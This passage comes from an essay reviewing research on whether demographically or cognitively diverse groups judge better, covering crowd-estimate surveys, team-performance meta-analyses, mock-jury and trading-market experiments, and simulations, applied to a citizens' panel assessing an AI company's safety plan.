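Nisbett denied that the link between social factors and judgment is reliable enough to call mixed crowds wiser in general, but he did not deny that social factors correlate with some judgments. Participants gave numbers and were not asked to find a gap in a plan or explain why an institution might fail, so the surveys are most relevant to a panel's forecasts.

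Baars found a similar result in a smaller study, a student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Baars analysed estimates by 162 people and picked samples that varied in one demographic characteristic at a time. The estimates within these samples were not significantly less correlated than those within uniform samples.

### How much people expect from diversity

The result surprised de Oliveira and Nisbett, so they tested whether it would surprise others. Their poster, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, covers three subjects from the earlier surveys. Online participants guessed what conservatives and liberals had predicted for two candidates in the Ohio primary, and what fans of Ohio State and Michigan had predicted for a football game between the two. Sixty-four people at a festival guessed what women and men had predicted about attendance at a show by a female folk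 act.

People overestimated how far identity had influenced the predictions. They also had to say whether averages from similar people or from different people would be more accurate, or whether there would be no difference:

| Subject | Expected mixed crowds to be more accurate | Correctly expected no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 58% | 18% |
| Sport | 56% | 17% |
| Entertainment | 84% | 10% |

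This preference for mixed crowds might at least have been consistent with a belief in strong group biases. To check, de Oliveira and Nisbett treated the imagined predictions as real and averaged them in simulated crowds, 1,000 times. Mixed crowds did no better for politics and sport. On the vote for Ted Cruz, mixed crowds had an error of 28.87 and uniform crowds 28.85. Mixing helped only for the folk show, where it reduced the error by about a quarter, from 8.39 to 6.37.

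People overestimated how much the groups differed, and they also wrongly expected differences of the size they imagined to cancel out. They probably overlooked the need for bracketing, which means that the group averages must fall on opposite sides of the truth for their errors to cancel. The averages people imagined did so only some of the time. Popular confidence in mixed panels is therefore weak evidence that such panels judge better.

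### Do demographics predict styles of thought?

People might reach similar numbers by different routes. Kilduff, Angelmar and Mehra looked at thinking more directly in *Top Management-Team Diversity and Firm Performance* (2000), a study of 159 managers who ran 35 simulated firms during executive courses. To their surprise, they found no evidence that a team's demographic diversity affected its measured cognitive diversity. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link, since a study of 35 teams would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about four times in five at the usual threshold for significance. But the result does count against a link strong enough for organisers to use demographics as a stand-in for how people think.

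Reynolds and Lewis (2017), in *Teams Solve Problems Faster When They're More Cognitively Diverse*, assert that gender, ethnicity and age do not predict cognitive diversity. They teach at business schools and have run a timed strategy exercise with more than 100 groups. They measure cognitive diversity with a questionnaire about how people approach change. One scale contrasts using existing knowledge with generating new knowledge, and the other contrasts relying on one's own expertise with organising other people's. They report scores for only six teams, which they use to link cognitive diversity to speed. They give no figures for the link between scores and demographics, so their assertion is much weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests.

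Their anecdotes are still useful as examples of how a group can have demographic diversity without cognitive diversity, or the reverse. A biotechnology team mixed in gender, age and ethnicity never finished the exercise. Its members were all scientists with doctorates who had joined the company to pursue their specialties, and they approached change in much the same way. Siblings of the same sex, generation and schooling differed a great deal in approach and finished quickly.

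Citizens' assemblies may have the same problem as the biotechnology team. An invitation, like a career, can attract people who think alike from every demographic group. Few of the people the Swiss organisers wrote to volunteered. People willing to spend four days discussing AI may resemble one another in curiosity, confidence or trust in public bodies more than they resemble neighbours of their own age and sex. Weighting the lottery by demographic category can't restore ways of thinking found mostly among people who didn't volunteer.

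The best-known evidence that background shapes thinking comes from comparisons between countries. Nisbett, Peng, Choi and Norenzayan argued in *Culture and Systems of Thought* (2001) that East Asians tend to attend to context and relationships, while Westerners tend to attend to an object and the category it belongs to. In an experiment from the same year, Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American students animated underwater scenes. The two groups mentioned the most prominent fish about equally often, but the Japanese students made about 60% more remarks about the background.

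Morris and Peng (1994) compared how an English-language and a Chinese-language newspaper explained two mass shootings in the United States. The English-language reporters put more weight on the killers' character, and the Chinese-language reporters put more on their circumstances. Such a difference could affect how people judge an AI company. A panellist who focuses on character might ask whether the company's leaders are honest, while one who focuses on circumstances might ask what its investors would do if the leaders delayed a product.

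This is the strongest support for Page's view in the research on thinking styles, but it is hard to apply to a panel. Most national assemblies draw their members from a single country, and if they mirror its population, recent immigrants from any one region will have few seats. The averages are also a poor guide to how any one person thinks, so inviting one person from Osaka can't be counted on to add a holistic thinker to the panel. Na, Nisbett and colleagues (2010) gave people ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking, and these separated cultural groups on average. Within a group, however, a person who scored as holistic on one measure was not reliably holistic on the others.

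### What twins add

If a shared background made people err alike, children who grew up in the same home should make poor estimates as a group. *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* (Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check this. Israeli twins looked at photographs of nine jars, which held between 120 and 607 candies, and each guessed alone how many were in each jar. The first study had 316 participants, averaging almost 12 years old, and the second had 286, averaging 16 and a half.

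Barneron and colleagues then averaged the guesses of pairs of people, some pairs being twins and others combining people from different families. The same guesses went into both kinds of pair, so a difference in accuracy could not come from one set of people being better at the task. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while non-identical twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in one home with the same parents.

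Unrelated pairs were more accurate than pairs of identical twins by 0.11 standard deviations in each study. Their guesses were further apart, less correlated and more often on opposite sides of the truth. That last pattern is more likely when errors are independent, according to the general reasoning in *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*. Unrelated pairs had no significant advantage over non-identical twins, but the difference between the results for the two kinds of twins was statistically clear only in the second study.

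Barneron and colleagues emphasise the benefit of genetic diversity, but their result for non-identical twins is more relevant to panels. Although they shared their age, parents and address, these twins were about as useful to each other as two children from different families. For this task, people needed very little difference in background to make sufficiently different errors. The study also does not support ethnic mixing on genetic grounds, since ordinary brothers and sisters already differed enough.

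Counting candies depends mostly on perception, and upbringing has little effect on it. The unrelated pairs were also similar in age and all came from Israel. The study can't show that two siblings would judge a company's promises as independently as two people from different countries and generations.

### When background does show

*Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* reports a more favourable result for mixed groups, from an experiment in which groups of about five or 25 people forecast geopolitical events. The organisers formed the groups using profiles that combined demographic, professional and psychological traits. Members made a first guess, searched online alone, and then debated with one another. The more similar two people's profiles were, the more correlated their forecasts became after the search. Diverse groups forecast better,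 and large groups benefited more than small ones, as one would expect from averaging.

Because the profiles combined so many traits, the experiment can't show how much sex, age or ethnicity contributed. But similar people's forecasts moved together after they had searched for information, so part of the link between background and judgment may come from what people look up and whom they believe. An assembly that gives everyone the same speakers and reading would suppress that source of variety. Letting members search on their own before they meet might preserve some of it.

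Differences in thinking can also help a crowd without differences in identity. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three experiments in which crowds that combined intuitive and analytical judgments were more accurate than crowds that used only one kind. In two of the experiments, errors were less correlated between people who judged in different ways than between people who judged in the same way. In the third, individual analytical judgments were more accurate than intuitive ones, but the mixed crowd was still more accurate than a purely analytical one. The researchers produced this variety by influencing how people approached the question, rather than by selecting people from different groups.

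When a panel looks for gaps in a safety plan, group averages matter less than whether any member has had a relevant experience. Including people from different groups can therefore help a lot even when group membership explains little of the variation between people. Suppose an automated system has wrongly refused a welfare payment to 10% of people in one group and 1% in another of the same size. Group membership explains only about 4% of the variation in who has had this experience, since most people in both groups have not. But drawing 20 panel members at random from each group, instead of all 40 from the second, raises the chance of including someone who has from 33% to 90%.

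That gain depends on choosing a category that correlates with the experience. If 5.5% of each group had been wrongly refused, the overall rate would be the same, and any 40 people would have a 90% chance of including at least one such person, whichever group they came from.

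## Do demographically diverse teams perform better?

The performance of real teams is a more direct test of inclusion than surveys of how people think. If demographic diversity improves judgment, for whatever reason, diverse teams should tend to do better work. But the results of individual studies can conflict. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ethnic diversity in public bodies, which Moon and Christensen (2020) linked to better performance and Pitts and Jarry (2009) linked to worse.

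Wallrich and colleagues therefore did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. They searched in 13 languages and found 615 suitable reports on workplace teams, containing 2,638 correlations between a measure of a team's diversity and a measure of its performance. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. A journal accepted the researchers' plan before they began collecting data systematically, which left them less freedom to pick the tests that gave the most striking results.

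### A correlation of 0.014

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Effects | Average correlation | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive | Level and field of education | 747 | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related | Length of service, function in the firm | 786 | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 |

The average correlations are all positive and statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are all clearly below 0.1. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, because it explains less than 1% of the variation in performance.

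A correlation of 0.014 means that demographic diversity accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in performance. If diversity and performance are both normally distributed, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams will do better about 50.4% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 would raise that to only 53.2%.

Replacing a uniform citizens' panel with a fully mixed one might be a larger change in diversity than the typical difference between two company teams. If the change is three standard deviations and the relationship is linear, performance would be expected to improve by 0.042 standard deviations, enough to move an average panel from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

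The true average correlation for demographic diversity may be lower still. When Wallrich and colleagues left out 23 papers with signs of reporting errors, the average was no longer statistically significant. They also estimated that only about a third of the expected significant negative correlations for demographic diversity had been published. Papers that set out to test a link between diversity and performance reported stronger correlations than papers that recorded diversity only as background, so people who read mainly the papers about diversity will probably get too favourable an impression.

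The average also covers categories with different results. Diversity of gender and nationality had small but significant positive correlations with performance, but diversity of age, ethnicity and level of education did not. So of the four categories the government in the opening example used to balance its panel, only gender shows a reliable average benefit, and it is tiny. Wallrich and colleagues speculate that the benefit comes from firms making better use of talent by recruiting from an under-represented group. A citizens' panel chosen by lottery would not gain in that way, because a lottery does not select for talent.

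### The spread around the average

The average correlation is near zero, but there are large effects in both directions. The credibility interval estimates how much the true correlations vary, after allowing for chance differences between small samples. For demographic diversity, about a tenth of the true correlations lie above 0.205 and a tenth below −0.178. If they follow a normal distribution, demographic diversity goes with noticeably better performance (a correlation above 0.1) in roughly 28% of cases and with noticeably worse performance (below −0.1) in roughly 22%.

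Wallrich and colleagues emphasise context in explaining when diversity helps teams, but they attribute only 1.7% of the variance in results to differences between samples of teams. About 92% lies between individual effects. In the same set of firms, for instance, gender diversity might go with higher sales while age diversity goes with lower ratings from managers. Much of the variance may therefore come from what researchers measured rather than where the teams worked, which makes it harder for organisers to find a setting in which inclusion reliably improves performance.

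The shape of the relationship is also uncertain. Almost all the studies assume a straight line, as if the first woman on a team of men made the same difference as the fifth. Of the 534 English-language reports, 33 tested for a curve, and many of these reported that moderately diverse teams did best. But Wallrich and colleagues judged that only one had properly checked whether performance fell at high levels of diversity or just stopped rising. An organiser therefore can't tell from this evidence whether one member of a small minority brings most of the available benefit or almost none.

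### When does diversity help more?

Diversity seems most likely to help on complex tasks, since they give a team more use for different knowledge and ideas. Wallrich and colleagues expected every kind of diversity to help more on such tasks, but they found this only for cognitive and job-related diversity, not for demographic diversity. Even on complex tasks, the average correlations with performance stayed below 0.1. When they tested several factors together, complexity had only a marginal effect for cognitive diversity and no significant effect for job-related diversity.

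Van Dijk, van Engen and van Knippenberg (2012), in *Defying conventional wisdom*, found a similar pattern in 146 studies. On highly complex tasks, performance correlated at 0.06 with job-related diversity and 0.01 with demographic diversity. They had predicted this, reasoning that complex work depends on knowledge from education, training and jobs. A team developing high-tech products is more likely to benefit from a mix of engineers, technicians and designers than from a mix of nationalities. By the same reasoning, a panel deciding whether a company's tests would catch a dangerous AI agent should look for members with different training before members of different ages.

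However, Wallrich and colleagues classified a task as complex if it required advanced education or extensive professional expertise, which put professional sports teams in the top category. Judging whether a company will keep a promise once it becomes expensive is hard but doesn't require a degree, so it might not count as complex on this scale. The finding therefore applies better to the technical parts of a safety plan than to the parts about institutions.

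Creative work shows a similar pattern. The average correlation with diversity of all kinds was 0.056 for creative or innovative outcomes, against 0.020 for other outcomes. For research and development teams it was 0.058, again against 0.020. Wallrich also contrasted creative with routine work when he spoke to the online magazine Persuasion for *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*. The advantage for creative outcomes came from cognitive and job-related diversity, not demographic diversity. Looking for gaps in a safety plan is closer to creative work than to routine work, so this is mildly encouraging for panels that are diverse in those first two ways.

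National culture made some difference too. Cognitive diversity was less favourably related to performance in more collectivist countries, where people put more weight on belonging to a group. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that pressure for cohesion keeps people from voicing different views. Demographic diversity was less favourably related to performance in countries with high power distance, where people more readily accept unequal authority.

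Few studies had recorded how authority was divided within a team, so Wallrich and colleagues used national power distance as a substitute. They take the result to suggest that teams should share authority widely enough for different perspectives to emerge. That is plausible advice for whoever chairs a citizens' panel, but the evidence for it is weak. Countries with high and low power distance differ in many other ways, and a national average is a poor guide to who dominates a particular meeting.

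### Who judges the performance?

Demographically diverse teams score worse when people rate their performance than when researchers measure it objectively, for example by sales or correct answers. Van Dijk and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between demographic diversity and rated performance, but only −0.01 with objective measures. The gap was wider for ethnic diversity, with correlations of −0.14 and −0.01, although only six studies of ethnic diversity had used objective measures. The negative ratings came mainly from leaders outside the team. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that stereotypes about minorities probably lower the ratings of teams that include them, while managers may favour teams that combine different professions.

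With far more data, Wallrich and colleagues also found that ratings and objective measures gave different results, although they found no difference between raters inside and outside the team. When they used only objective measures, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the team, the average correlation for demographic diversity rose from 0.014 to 0.025, and the one for job-related diversity fell from 0.042 to 0.025. The apparent advantage of job-related diversity therefore disappeared on average.

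Bias may explain the gap, but studies with objective measures may also cover different kinds of work, since sales are easier to count than good ideas. Still, a government that wants to know whether a mixed citizens' panel has judged a safety plan better than a uniform one should have assessors read both panels' reports without knowing who wrote them. Otherwise the assessors may judge the panels by their membership, and those who favour inclusion could err in the opposite direction from the managers in these studies.

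### Earlier meta-analyses

Most earlier syntheses also found small average correlations, though those for demographic diversity tended to be slightly negative. *The Role of Context in Work Team Diversity Research* (Joshi and Roh, 2009) combined 39 studies of 8,757 teams. According to Wallrich and colleagues' summary, the correlation with performance was −0.03 for diversity of gender, ethnicity or age and 0.04 for diversity of education, function or length of service. Bell and colleagues (2011) found that gender and ethnic diversity went with worse performance, particularly in innovation, while a mix of functions went with better performance. The negative link appeared in field studies but not in laboratory studies. None of these correlations was larger than 0.1.

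A 2010 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.16 between cultural diversity and creativity, the most encouraging earlier figure for inclusion. Wallrich and colleagues, who collected many more results, did not find that demographic diversity especially benefits creative work, though few of their results concerned ethnicity.

Wallrich and colleagues expected newer studies to show better results for diverse teams, since many prejudices have weakened, but they found no such trend. Their average was probably slightly positive, rather than slightly negative like earlier ones, because they searched more widely and used results that earlier researchers had left out. Joshi and Roh had also found that demographic diversity did more harm in teams that worked closely together or stayed together for a long time. With more data, neither factor made a clear difference to the results for demographic diversity.

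*The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance* (Triana, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied less visible differences in personality, values and culture. In 94 papers covering 24,425 teams, these differences were associated with more conflict and less effective teamwork. Their average correlation with performance was −0.01. These results give no reason to expect that balancing an assembly by political outlook will generally improve its performance.

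### From company teams to a citizens' panel

Few of the teams in this research resemble a citizens' panel. Wallrich and colleagues excluded teams of more than 25, reasoning that members of larger groups rarely all interact with one another, so their data don't cover a panel of 40 unless it works mostly at small tables. Their teams also consisted mainly of people whom employers had chosen for a job, whereas members of a citizens' panel are chosen by lottery and may have no relevant skills.

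About 43% of the effects came from top management teams. Researchers often judge these teams by their company's financial results, which depend on much besides the executives' judgment. Suppose diversity affects profit only by improving judgment, and the correlation between good judgment and profit is 0.3. The correlation between diversity and profit is then 0.3 times the correlation between diversity and judgment. Wallrich and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.011 between diversity of all kinds and financial performance, which would imply a correlation of about 0.04 between diversity and judgment. If the correlation between judgment and profit were only 0.1, the implied correlation would be 0.11, just above the threshold they set for a result that matters. The data from management teams therefore do not rule out a modest benefit to judgment.

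There is also little evidence on ethnicity, which accounted for only 9% of the demographic effects, or about 100. Gender and age together made up 73%. The studies therefore do little to test the idea that ethnic minorities should be on a panel because they have had different dealings with the police, employers or welfare offices. Hardly any of the teams had to identify how an automated system affects people.

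The studies also measured less than the label "cognitive diversity" suggests. For 60% of these effects, researchers recorded the level or field of people's education. Most of the rest concerned traits such as personality, values and intelligence. A physicist and a lawyer may search for answers differently, but a difference in degree subject doesn't show that they do, and two physicists may differ more. The average of 0.020 therefore doesn't test the Hong-Page theorem, which concerns differences in perspectives and heuristics. It is better evidence about whether organisers can improve a group by balancing its members' education, as many assemblies do. On average, diversity in level of education had no significant relationship with performance.

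Correlations also cannot show what diversity causes. A successful firm may attract a wider range of applicants, or a struggling one may bring in outsiders to rescue it. Experiments would help separate cause from effect, but Wallrich and colleagues found few, mostly in artificial laboratory settings, with results that did not differ significantly from those of other studies. They argue that the weak correlations are still informative, because a strong and general benefit should have been visible across so many teams.

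That argument is persuasive against the claim that mixing improves teams in general, but less so against the possibility that it has a benefit that something else cancels out. Wallrich and colleagues think that diverse teams may gain from a wider range of knowledge and ideas but lose about as much from friction between social groups. In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues do find that members of demographically diverse teams sort one another into social groups more. If the gains are real, a well-run panel might keep them while avoiding some of the losses.

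The meta-analysis has the least evidence on when diversity helps. Wallrich and colleagues planned to test whether it helps more in teams that value it and in teams whose members feel safe to speak up, but they had to drop both tests because too few studies reported either condition. On a citizens' panel, these conditions determine whether the retired nurse who asks about ignored alarms gets an answer or stops asking. Since the meta-analysis, Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025) have reviewed research on what happens inside diverse teams in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*.

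## Can a mixed group reason better even if its members think alike?

Even if all 40 panellists would examine the safety plan in much the same way when working alone, a mixed panel might do better than a uniform one, because people may behave differently when they can see that the others are unlike them. For example, a member who hears that the company's tests look thorough may be more likely to check that claim on a mixed panel than among similar people.

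*Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could work. In information elaboration, group members exchange, discuss and combine information relevant to their task. The paper divides this into three steps. Members share what they know, each works out what follows from it given what he or she already knew, and they then share those conclusions and begin again. When the retired nurse describes the alarms that her colleagues ignored, an engineer might realise that the company's warning system has the same weakness. Another member might then ask who reads the warnings at night. Elaboration fails if the nurse keeps quiet or if nobody thinks her remark through.

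Visible differences could improve a group's reasoning even if its members think alike, because people expect those who look different to hold different views. They may then prepare more carefully and listen for disagreement. People also tend to assume that others like themselves are right and ought to agree with them, so in a uniform group they may check each other's claims too little and hesitate to dissent. A mixed group could weaken both habits.

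People in a mixed group may well be wrong to expect different views. De Oliveira and Nisbett found that people overestimate how much social groups differ in their predictions, but that mistake could still make people more careful. Steel and colleagues point out that some of the benefit may therefore depend on stereotyping and on distrust of outsiders.

### White jurors in mixed juries

*On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) compared 29 six-person mock juries. Fourteen were all white, and 15 had four white and two Black members. The 200 participants, including 26 alternates who left before deliberations, were eligible jurors from Michigan, and most were on jury duty. Each participant watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then voted privately. The juries then deliberated for up to an hour.

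The mixed juries talked for longer, at 50.7 minutes on average against 38.5. They raised 30.5 of the 46 facts on a checklist, against 25.9 for the all-white juries, and made 4.1 inaccurate statements instead of 7.3. Much of the difference came from the white jurors:

| Average per juror | White, all-white jury | White, mixed jury | Black, mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted guilty before discussion | 50.5% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
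| Facts raised first | 4.32 | 5.27 | 4.70 |
| Inaccurate statements | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The mixed juries raised about 4.6 more facts than the all-white juries. Their four white jurors each raised 0.95 more facts than white jurors in all-white juries did, which accounts for 3.8 of the 4.6. The two Black jurors account for the other 0.8. The mixed juries also made 3.1 fewer inaccurate statements, and by the same arithmetic, their white jurors account for about 1.9 of that difference.

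White jurors on mixed juries were also more willing to discuss racism. The subject came up in five all-white juries, and each time somebody objected that it was not relevant. It came up in nine mixed juries, and somebody objected in only two.

Part of the change appeared in private votes cast before anyone had spoken, so an exchange of information can't explain all of it. But a more lenient vote is not necessarily more accurate. Only one of the 29 juries convicted the defendant, so Sommers could not usefully compare verdicts. The counts of facts and errors are better evidence of careful reasoning because coders could check them against the video, although they could also see which juries were mixed.

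Sommers suspects that sitting with Black jurors reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice. The experiment did not measure the white jurors' motives, and Sommers accepts that they may have wanted the other jurors' approval. If Sommers is right, the benefit may be largest when prejudice is an obvious danger, as in the trial of a Black defendant. A panel reviewing an AI company's safety plan will seldom think about prejudice unless it is discussing whether a system treats ethnic groups differently.

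There were no all-Black juries either, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of mixing from the effect of having Black jurors. Sommers explained to the interviewer Gardella that the court did not allow the study to change the makeup of the remaining jury pool.

### An outsider joins the group

Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) tested the idea by asking members of fraternities and sororities, the social clubs of American universities, to solve a murder mystery. Club membership had nothing to do with solving it. Each student read the case and picked a suspect. Three members of the same club then discussed the case for five minutes before a fourth student joined them, either from their own club or from another. The newcomer had picked the same suspect as none, one or two of the three.

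Groups joined by an outsider were more likely to name the right culprit in all three conditions. Their advantage was larger when the outsider agreed with someone in the group, so it can't have come only from the outsider's new opinion, a point Phillips made in a release from the Kellogg School of Management (2009).

Phillips and colleagues think social discomfort explains the result. A student who agrees with an outsider against her own friends risks annoying them, so she examines the reasons for the disagreement more closely. Agreement with a friend has the opposite effect. According to *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, members who sided with a newcomer from their own group felt validated but performed worse than those who did not.

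The groups with outsiders were also less confident in their answers and rated their discussions as less effective, even though they did better. An organiser who relies on a last-day satisfaction survey could therefore misjudge how well a citizens' panel reasoned.

The experiment is good evidence that a social difference can help even when it has no bearing on the task. But it compared outsiders with members of a close social circle. The members of a citizens' panel are mostly strangers, even if they share an age and a sex, so a uniform panel may have much less of the comfortable agreement that an outsider would disrupt. And Rink and colleagues concluded in 2013, after reviewing 50 years of research, that groups relatively seldom use what newcomers know.

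### Traders who trusted too much

The largest claimed effect comes from *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014). A price bubble forms when traders keep buying an asset for more than it is worth. Levine and colleagues randomly assigned 180 people in Southeast Asia and North America to 30 markets of six traders each. In 16 markets, everyone belonged to the locally dominant ethnic group. The other 14 each included at least one member of an ethnic minority.

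The six traders sat together in a waiting room, where they could see one another. Each then went to a separate cubicle and received all the information needed to calculate the stocks' true value. They traded for real money over ten rounds and could see every offer and sale, but not who made them.

Prices in the mixed markets matched true values 58% better. The mixed markets scored about 0.3 higher in both regions on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. Traders in uniform markets were more likely to accept offers above the true value, apparently because they assumed others had good reasons for their prices. Their errors also seemed more alike, though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

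*Hidden figures* points out that the offers were anonymous. Traders knew their market was mixed but not who had made which offer, so they can't have singled out offers from people of another ethnicity for suspicion. If distrust explains the result, they must have become more careful about everyone's offers.

In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, the finance professor Varma (2014) finds the theory plausible but doubts the experiment. It included no markets made up only of minority traders, so it can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of having minority traders present. That second effect could matter because members of a minority who train in business or finance might be unusually able. Varma also notes that the ethnically uniform markets in Southeast Asia priced more accurately than the mixed ones in North America, which suggests large differences between the people in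 the two places.

Levine and colleagues partly answer this question. Before trading began, each participant priced stocks alone in ten hypothetical situations, and those assigned to mixed markets did no better than those assigned to uniform ones. Accuracy then improved during trading in the mixed markets and fell in the uniform ones. However, one exceptional trader would barely change the average of six people's answers but could still hold prices down by selling whenever they rose too high. Settling the matter would require markets made up entirely of minority traders.

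Levine and colleagues found the same result in a second region with different ethnic groups, which makes a fluke less likely. But 30 markets is a small sample for such a large effect, and in 2019 Steel and colleagues still considered it unclear how well such findings would replicate.

### When going along with the group is a mistake

*Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity* (Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2018) tested conformity more directly. The researchers placed each white participant in a group of four that had to choose among college applicants. The other three members worked for the researchers and routinely endorsed applicants who were clearly worse. Participants went along with them less often when the group was racially mixed.

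Gaither and colleagues found the same pattern online, where participants could not react to anyone's face or tone of voice. In a third study, they added a mixed group with another white member, and participants conformed less there too. The evidence suggested that white people in all-white groups were more likely to reconsider their choice after learning what the others had chosen.

The other members were wrong by design, so independence always helped. On a real panel, the others will often be right. If an engineer correctly explains what a test can detect, a member who distrusts the explanation will make a worse judgment. Reducing conformity helps only when people would otherwise give too much weight to one another's views.

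### How much distrust is useful?

Fazelpour and Steel, two of the philosophers who described these mechanisms in 2019, later simulated them. In their simulation, agents have to find out which of two options succeeds more often. In each round, every agent tries the option it rates higher, then updates its estimates using its own results and those of its neighbours in a network.

Two numbers, α and β, represent an agent's belief about an option, and its estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After *n* trials with *s* successes, the estimate becomes

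(α + s)/(α + β + n).

Each agent belongs to one of two groups and weights results from the other group by a trust factor *w*. At *w* = 1 the agent trusts those results completely, and at *w* = 0 it ignores them.

Suppose an agent rates option A at 0.5, with α and β both equal to 2, and option B at 0.4. A neighbour tries A ten times and by bad luck succeeds only twice. If the agent fully trusts the neighbour, it lowers its estimate for A to (2 + 2)/(4 + 10) = 0.29 and switches to B. With a trust factor of 0.1, the ten trials count as one and the two successes as 0.2. The estimate falls only to (2 + 0.2)/(4 + 1) = 0.44, so the agent tries A again. This matters if A is actually better, because once everyone has abandoned it, nobody collects the results that would reveal the mistake.

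Fazelpour and Steel counted a group as successful if all its agents agreed on the better option within a fixed number of rounds. When every agent could see every other agent's results, groups did best with intermediate trust between the two sides, second worst with complete trust, and worst with almost no trust (*w* = 0.005). The advantage of intermediate trust was greater when the two sides were close to equal in size. In sparser networks, where misleading results spread more slowly, increasing distrust made little difference at first and then did serious harm.

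In another simulation, agents also felt pressure to choose what was popular among members of their own side. The other side's choices didn't add to this pressure, but the presence of its members weakened it, so the maximum pressure in a group split five and five was half that in a uniform group of ten. Mixed groups did better than uniform ones when the desire to conform was weak. When it was stronger, uniform groups did better, because mixed groups tended to split into two camps that stuck to different options.

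These simulations assume that people trust outsiders less and feel less pressure to agree with them, so they are not evidence that real people do. They do show that the mechanism is coherent, since the agents' group membership had no connection with their ability or initial beliefs. They also show that it may work only under narrow conditions. Fazelpour and Steel warn managers not to take the results as a reason to stir up distrust among employees.

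### Why working teams don't show the benefit

If mixed company made people more careful in general, diverse teams at work should show more information elaboration. Traylor and colleagues' meta-analysis, *It's about the process, not the product*, combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams and found no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration. It did link demographic diversity to more social categorization (sorting people into "us" and "them").

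Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor, in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, reached a similar conclusion about elaboration from 218 non-experimental studies. Teams with more ethnic diversity elaborated information slightly less, while diversity of gender, age, education, function or experience had no significant effect on elaboration. Unlike Traylor and colleagues, they found no significant effect on social categorization.

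This is stronger evidence about ordinary workplaces than any of the experiments, because it covers so many teams. But workplace teams differ from the experimental groups in ways that could hide or remove the benefit. Colleagues know one another, so someone who once expected an older engineer to disagree may have learned that he rarely does. They also have ranks and careers to protect. A four-day citizens' assembly is more like the experiments in these respects.

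Studies that ask team members how well they exchange information may also miss some of the benefit. In the murder mystery, groups with an outsider thought their discussions were less effective, although they reached better answers. Reinert and colleagues add that researchers studying diverse teams have paid too little attention to how social and informational processes affect each other.

Social categorization can also stop people from speaking. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) found a substantial gender gap in speaking and influence in experimental discussion groups. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously, and when groups with many women decided by majority. A panel with a few women at each table and a majority vote could therefore look inclusive while men dominate its discussions.

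More thorough discussion does not always help either. In an experiment with 97 mixed-gender teams, members had more influence on the discussion when others saw them as more competent. When those impressions were wrong, thorough discussion made the team perform worse. On the citizens' panel, a confident man who once managed a software project might persuade his table that the tests are adequate, even if a quieter woman there has spent years testing software.

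Sommers gave each mixed jury two Black members because the only minority member of a group may keep quiet and is less likely to influence the majority. This is a problem for a panel that mirrors the population, because a small minority may get only one seat, and that member will be alone at any small table. If the minority has two members, they could sit together, but most tables would then have no one from that minority.

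Shared beliefs might help a mixed group work together. Solomon and Hall (2023), in *When (Non)Differences Make a Difference*, argue that demographic diversity often fails to bring the expected benefits because of problems with social integration. They examine whether combining it with a shared ideology can encourage more complex thinking and overcome political bias in decisions. If that combination is what works, organisers who balance an assembly by political outlook as well as by sex and age may be removing the shared beliefs that let members use their differences.

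### Polling the panel instead

A mixed group can reduce conformity only if its members know who else is in the group and respond to what the others say or do. If a government sends 40 people a questionnaire and averages their answers, nobody can follow a mistaken majority, so a mixed membership has no conformity to reduce. For the same reason, de Oliveira and Nisbett's surveys, which averaged separate estimates, aren't evidence against this effect.

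The pricing test in Levine and colleagues' experiment illustrates this most clearly. The traders had already seen one another but priced the stocks alone, and mixed and uniform groups were equally accurate. Their accuracy differed only when traders could accept or refuse one another's prices.

The private votes in Sommers's experiment are an exception, because white jurors voted differently before any discussion. Those jurors knew they would soon defend their views to the others, and the case made race hard to ignore. A questionnaire might therefore show some effect if members fill it in after they meet and while they still expect a discussion. People who answer from home and never meet have no such reason to take more care.

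Conformity can make a group's average estimate much less accurate. Suppose 40 people estimate how likely a harm is, with individual errors that have a variance of 1 and no shared bias. If their errors are independent, the expected squared error of their average is 1/40, or 0.025, whether or not the panel is mixed. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, it is (1 + 39*r*)/40. If discussion produces a correlation of 0.5 in a uniform panel and 0.3 in a mixed one, the expected squared error is 0.51 for the uniform panel and 0.32 for the mixed one.

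With these invented correlations, mixing removes over a third of the error, but both panels still do far worse than 40 people who never spoke. For a forecast, an organiser might do better to collect estimates separately than to rely on a mixed group to limit the errors that discussion introduces. A search for gaps in a safety plan does need discussion, because someone who notices a gap has to tell the others, and they have to take it seriously enough to follow it up.

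## Do demographic groups judge AI risk differently, and why?

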